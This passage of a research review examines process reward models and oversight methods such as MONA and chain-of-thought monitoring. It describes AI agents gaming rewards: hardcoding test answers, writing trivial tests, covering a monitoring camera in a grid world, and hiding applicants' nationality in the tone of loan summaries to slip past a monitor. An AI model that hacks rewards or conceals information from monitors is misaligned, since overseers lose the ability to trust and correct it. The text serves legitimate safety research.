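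ReasonFlux-PRM cuts traces at double line breaks, as the older PRMs do, so better boundaries cannot explain its advantage. It had more suitable training data, GPT-4o's judgments and a score for the whole trace. There is therefore more evidence that the older PRMs did poorly on reasoning models' traces because of outdated training and weak judging than because of bad step definitions. However, Zou and colleagues did not test whether better boundaries would have improved ReasonFlux-PRM as well.

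### Subjects other than mathematics

The results on GPQA-Diamond suggest that step scores can be useful in science, at least for questions with a known answer. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different obstacle to using PRMs across subjects, which is that the qualities of a good step may differ between subjects. Its method, DG-PRM, takes outputs that already have steps and changes how a judge scores those steps.

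A language model first compares good and bad answers and lists why the good ones are better. DG-PRM groups these reasons into a tree, with broad criteria above more specific ones. For each new step, the judge selects the criteria that seem relevant and scores the step on each. When comparing candidate steps for training, DG-PRM ranks one above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids having to decide how much weight to give clarity compared with, say, factual accuracy.

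On PRMBench, the method raised R1's score as a judge from 69.5 to 76.5 and that of a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 from 52.6 to 65.2. The criteria it selected varied with the subject. It applied an average of 2.3 broad criteria and 1.3 specific ones to each step in general science answers, compared with 0.9 broad and 3.7 specific in chemistry answers.

Yin and colleagues also tested transfer by applying criteria from general science, and from a set of yes-or-no questions on school science, to chemistry questions. DG-PRM held up well, while a reward model trained on outcomes lost much of its accuracy. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues had expected PRMs to transfer less well than outcome reward models. But these subjects are fairly similar, and all the questions have short answers that can be right or wrong.

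Open-ended tasks are a harder case because they rarely have an official answer. Yin and colleagues trained a model with DG-PRM and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of other models on two sets of general chat tasks. The model did nearly as well as one trained on human step labels. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o judged whole responses, so we can't tell from this test whether the scores for individual steps were right, or whether it makes sense to score an essay paragraph by paragraph.

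Like the survey, the method does not solve the problem of dividing code into steps, which is hard because a line in the middle of a loop may mean little by itself. A coding agent avoids part of this difficulty because each file edit or test run is a separate action, and the software records where that action begins and ends.

### When actions set the boundaries

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this natural division. A step is one message from the agent, which may include a call to a tool such as a search engine or a command line. The benchmark has 1,000 traces from five models, covering question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. Because the step boundaries are already given, it comes close to testing DeepSeek's second complaint, about judging steps, separately from the first, about defining them.

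Annotators labeled each of the 8,509 steps +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. The 0 label covered exploration, such as opening a valid web address that turned out to be unavailable. After a mistake, every step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the mistake or moved to an unrelated part of the task. Finding and correcting an earlier error got +1.

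These rules suit the trace about multiples better than searching for the first wrong step. Step 2 would get −1, step 3 would get +1 for catching the error, and the idle suggestion in step 4 would get 0. Annotators still have to decide which later steps depend on a mistake. An agent may also be unable to undo some mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file or emailing the wrong person.

Two experts labelled each trace separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They would have agreed on about 53% by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. This is good agreement on individual steps, but if disagreements were independent, they would agree on every step in fewer than four in ten traces of average length. In practice, disagreements probably cluster.

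Fan and colleagues also gave the annotators official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, because pilot studies had found much more ambiguity in the complex tasks. Seeing the same suggestions may have made the annotators agree more often, even though they were told to check every step themselves. They did not simply copy the models, since the final labels matched those of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 67% to 72% of steps.

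Even with the step boundaries settled, three capable models disagreed with the experts on about three steps in ten. Fan and colleagues found that models tend to judge steps too generously and have trouble telling harmless exploration from an error. In one customer-service example, an agent accepts a user's claim without using the tool that could verify it. Nothing in the message is obviously false, so recognising the mistake requires knowing what the agent should have checked.

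Smaller judge models often fail to locate the first error. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters had average first-error accuracies of 41.5% to 43.7% on the benchmark before training, and that all three remained below 50% after training with TIPS. Before training, the judges did better on customer-service tasks, which took 13 to 16 steps on average, than on web research tasks, which took 4 to 8, so longer traces were not always harder. The kind of judgment required seems to matter more than the number of step boundaries.

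Step labels also give information that outcomes don't. In one set of tool-use tasks, 64.3% of the steps in failed traces were correct. In successful web research traces, 12.4% of the steps were wrong. Fan and colleagues found that combining step judgments with outcome judgments helped in choosing among several attempts.

Averaging the step scores is still unsafe when steps have natural boundaries. Of the five agents, the one that completed the fewest tasks had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early on difficult tasks and so avoided the errors that a longer attempt would have produced. A reward based on that share would encourage agents to quit early. An agent under training could also pad its work with harmless tool calls to collect more positive scores, although this has more drawbacks than inserting blank lines, because each call takes time and may change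 something.

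## What the dispute means for overseeing how a model reasons

Most of the evidence so far measures whether step rewards help a model solve more problems. Developers may also supervise the process to keep the model reasoning in ways that people understand and would endorse. A reward can serve one of these aims and fail the other, because they require different things of a step.

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the second aim in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for the research organisation Ought. They contrast systems trained end to end on final results with systems built from subtasks that people can understand, where people supervise the reasoning steps directly. They prefer supervising the process for two reasons. First, some tasks have no outcome data, since nobody can wait decades to check a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. Second, a system trained on outcomes learns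 to improve the measured outcome, which may eventually be easier to do by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. The first reason is partly about capability, so the aims overlap, but the second would hold even if outcome training produced the more capable system.

One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples is someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The process is to clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's population, design and risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. These steps are defined before the model writes anything, so nobody has to find them in a finished trace. But each step must make sense by itself, and they call reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones the fundamental problem in building such a system. DeepSeek says something similar is hard to do for general reasoning.

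They also expected constant pressure to abandon the approach, because training all the parts together on one overall measure can almost always improve that measure. The parts then lose their separate meanings.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested whether the choice of supervision affects how a model reasons. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. One version started from five worked examples, then trained on its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision. Each version answered by majority vote over 96 attempts.

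The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the answers wrong and the process-trained model 22.3%. Among solutions with correct answers, however, human raters found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model correctly answered 12, but it wrote in its solution that "there are 2 days in a day".

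These figures are old, and they were imprecise at the time. The rates of faulty reasoning are 7.9% and 4.8% if a fault counts only when both raters saw it, but 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. The process-trained model also learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement, so they differed in more than the kind of feedback.

Step labels were not essential for sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, then used it to train the model that had started from five examples and to choose among its solutions. This lowered the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. When they started from the imitation-trained model instead, the rate was 3.4% after reinforcement learning with this reward model and 3.8% with a PRM trained on human step labels.

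The likely explanation is that the outcome-trained reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in domains other than mathematics, where a bad step is more likely to improve the measured outcome. For instance, manipulating a user may raise the satisfaction that the user reports.

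In mathematics, the two aims mostly agree because faulty steps tend to produce wrong answers. The annotators' instructions were based on this, and defined a major mistake as a step that was false or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Most experiments on PRMs use mathematics, so they provide little evidence about steps that are effective but unacceptable.

### Steps that work and steps that people approve

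Suppose a coding agent has to write a sorting function, and the tests use only three lists. The agent writes, "The tests never change, so I'll store the three sorted lists and return those." Nearly every continuation passes the tests, so the prefix value is close to 1, but any reviewer would reject the step. In another task, the agent writes, "I should ask the user before deleting these records." Asking may lower the chance of finishing the task, which would lower the prefix value even though the step is right.

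The rollouts are accurate in both cases, but they measure whether a step leads to success as the tests define it, which is not what an overseer wants to know. This matters for DeepSeek's objection because prefix values are the easiest way around it. A developer who wants oversight can't rely on prefix values alone, and needs steps that a person, or a model standing in for one, can understand well enough to approve or reject.

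### Rewarding one action at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that replaces feedback from later events with such approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for both its immediate reward and later ones, but MONA uses only the immediate reward. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as promising.

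In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that should pass them. A language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's reward depends on how many of the agent's own tests it passes. The agent can therefore cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial. The table uses invented rewards to show why ordinary training favours this.

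| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing these tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Under MONA, the agent isn't rewarded for making the coding task easier when it writes the tests, so training doesn't favor trivial ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice that the tests are trivial.

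The results matched the prediction in the table. Over ten runs of each method, agents with ordinary training earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse code, as judged by high-quality tests the agents had never seen. Both groups received the same reward information. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, but this did not become a habit.

Farquhar and colleagues built this environment to make the cheat possible, and it has only two steps. They also had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often such hacks arise in ordinary training or how much MONA would reduce performance on realistic tasks.

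MONA needs a definition of a step, which Farquhar and colleagues give in a footnote. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could take into account. Natural examples are a turn of dialogue or a single web request. The definition doesn't mention reasoning, so everything the agent thinks before it acts belongs to the same step. This avoids DeepSeek's difficulty with dividing up thoughts, but it also means that the thoughts aren't supervised separately.

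### When approval comes from rollouts

A second experiment tests approval that depends on results. The agent reviews invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrites each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalises any mention of it. It then accepts or rejects the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. In the data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, while whether the applicant's cash flow is positive or negative predicts it 70% of the time.

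With ordinary training, the agent never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant, who should be accepted according to the data, it described the finances neutrally. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the agent instead emphasized how little income was left after expenses. Agents trained with MONA did not do this, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions.

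Farquhar and colleagues then changed where MONA's approval came from, but kept the same step boundary and still gave the agent credit for only one action at a time. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary, which is essentially a rollout label. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries again, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

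They conclude that approval must not depend on observing what an action leads to, and they cite *Math-Shepherd*'s labelling method as one that this rules out. When a PRM is meant to improve capability, using rollouts means that it hardly matters where steps begin and end, but in oversight rollouts can bring back the hacks that an overseer wants to prevent.

The alternatives differ in how much they rely on the overseer's foresight. In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to ask how useful the action looks, assuming the agent will continue the task. This allows plans that the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out. An overseer could also delegate the prediction, for example to a betting market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly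 bet on a high reward without explaining why. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out each task in the real environment and rewards the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How large a step can safely be

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step. In the programming experiment, the agent can write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected output, which takes no planning across steps. If the agent wrote the tests and the code in a single action, it would receive the combined rewards of 1.6 and 2.0 from the table, and training would favour trivial tests again. Joining two steps makes a progress reward less precise, but it can remove MONA's protection altogether.

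Giving an agent credit for several later steps has a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world where the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode after the first block, but the agent can cover the camera's view with a block and then score twice. An agent that considered only its current reward and approval did not learn to do this, but one with a longer horizon did. However, when the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A weak overseer may therefore have to accept more risk of hacking to get useful work.

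Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm at once. One step size may not satisfy both conditions. How large a step the overseer can evaluate depends on the overseer's abilities, while the harm a single action can do grows with the agent's abilities. They acknowledge that the limit may be severe for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows where it lies.

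Making steps very small creates a different problem. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a critique of the same general approach, Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. This is a short, clearly bounded action, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether it is worth taking. Because the AI cares only about approval, the auditor must both confirm that the email is sensible and distinguish it from thousands of similar proposals that would not advance the project. Byrnes thinks an auditor could do this only by repeating much of the work that led to the proposal.

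The same essay shows that a small action can have a great deal of reasoning behind it. An AI might think unobserved for five hours and then propose one email. That still counts as a single step as long as the AI had no contact with the outside world in the meantime. Byrnes accepts that the approach removes the incentive to seek power through a series of real actions. But an AI that plans for hours may acquire unintended long-term aims, and it may act on them when circumstances change. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour.

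Researchers disagree about how much this training would limit what a system can do. Byrnes doubts that a system trained this way could accomplish anything significant, but allows that good counterarguments may exist. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA could produce superhuman agents, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one and carrying it out. They concede that an agent trained with MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that experts first took for a blunder in a 2016 Go match. An agent could explain such a move to its overseer, but that would also give it more opportunity to persuade the overseer of something false.

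### Reading a whole chain of thought

An overseer can also read everything a model writes before it acts, without scoring the steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of misconduct. It can flag a single suspicious sentence, regardless of where the paragraph breaks fall. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

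This can work because models sometimes have to write in order to reason. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Long chains of dependent reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which is usually in ordinary language. Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done without writing. In tests, some have revealed their misconduct with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

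A monitor can also make mistakes that would be harmful in a PRM. Korbak and colleagues point out that even frequent false alarms may be tolerable if the developer can easily sample another response. When a PRM is used in reinforcement learning, a false alarm would teach the model to avoid a harmless thought.

The difficulty begins when a developer uses the monitor's verdict as a reward. When training rewards only outcomes, the written reasoning only has to help produce a good result, so there is little pressure for it to look innocent. Korbak and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues for the concern that optimising the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. A model that loses reward for writing "Let's hack" may stop hacking, or may only stop writing the sentence. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor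 to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

Their loan experiment shows that a model can learn to get information past a monitor, but the penalty apparently did not cause the concealment. In one run, they mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent gained by mentioning nationality. It still left nationality unstated and hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality and that training built on this habit.

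PRMs and monitors may therefore interfere with each other. A PRM that rewards reasoning for looking sound encourages the model to write text that looks sound, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Outcome rewards, which DeepSeek prefers, avoid this pressure, but Korbak and colleagues warn that large amounts of outcome training may also make reasoning less legible. They don't rule out process supervision, which might lead models to reason more safely, and they say that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss in monitorability.

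The harm from training on a model's reasoning probably depends on what the reward measures. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their method uses no monitor, no labels and no judgment about whether the reasoning looks acceptable. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested, each of which had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. The reward supports oversight without approving or rejecting any step. It can't make the reasoning good, since an honest account of a bad plan is also informative.

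Reading whole traces saves the effort of marking step boundaries, but a person or model still has to understand the text. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues note that people may need models' help to understand work that is near or above their own level.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning works only if the model writes that reasoning down. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that a written solution need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen inside the network. More reasoning now seems to happen inside the network than before. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.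 In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that better base models and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), GPT-6 Astra was able to solve problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

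No rule for dividing a trace can recover a step that isn't in it. If a model works out the class average silently and writes only "84", a rollout label after that line will correctly be high and an outcome reward will still work, but an overseer who wants to know how the model got there has nothing to examine. This is less of a problem for MONA than for a monitor of reasoning, because MONA's overseer judges the proposed action and doesn't need to see the thoughts behind it. That overseer still has to recognise a harmful action without seeing any stated intention.

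### Whether the objection weakens oversight

DeepSeek's objection is arguably a bigger problem for oversight than for capability training. A developer who wants more correct answers can use prefix values and usually loses little from poorly placed step boundaries. An overseer who gives up rollouts needs pieces of work that people can judge in advance, and nobody has shown that all reasoning divides into such pieces. Mistakes are also more dangerous in oversight. A PRM that misjudges one step in twenty may still raise a model's average score, but if the misjudged steps include harmful ones that earn high rewards, training will make the model take those harmful steps more often.

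The case against is that DeepSeek had difficulty defining "fine-grain" steps of thought, while much of oversight concerns actions, whose boundaries software already records. Overseers can also impose steps where none exist by requiring an agent to submit a plan and wait for approval before it continues. This may make the agent slower or less capable, but it doesn't require a theory of reasoning. To examine the reasoning itself, overseers can use a monitor to flag a passage, or a verifier like DeepSeekMath-V2's to describe a fault, without a rule for where steps end.

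The second case is stronger for agents that take frequent, small actions. It is weaker for a system that reasons for hours before delivering a complete research plan or a large program, because a single approval then covers everything and the overseer has to divide the work to check it. The objection is strongest here, but sensible boundaries would only make checking possible. In the loan experiment, the monitor read the whole summary, which was already a separate step, and still missed the nationality hidden in the summary's tone.
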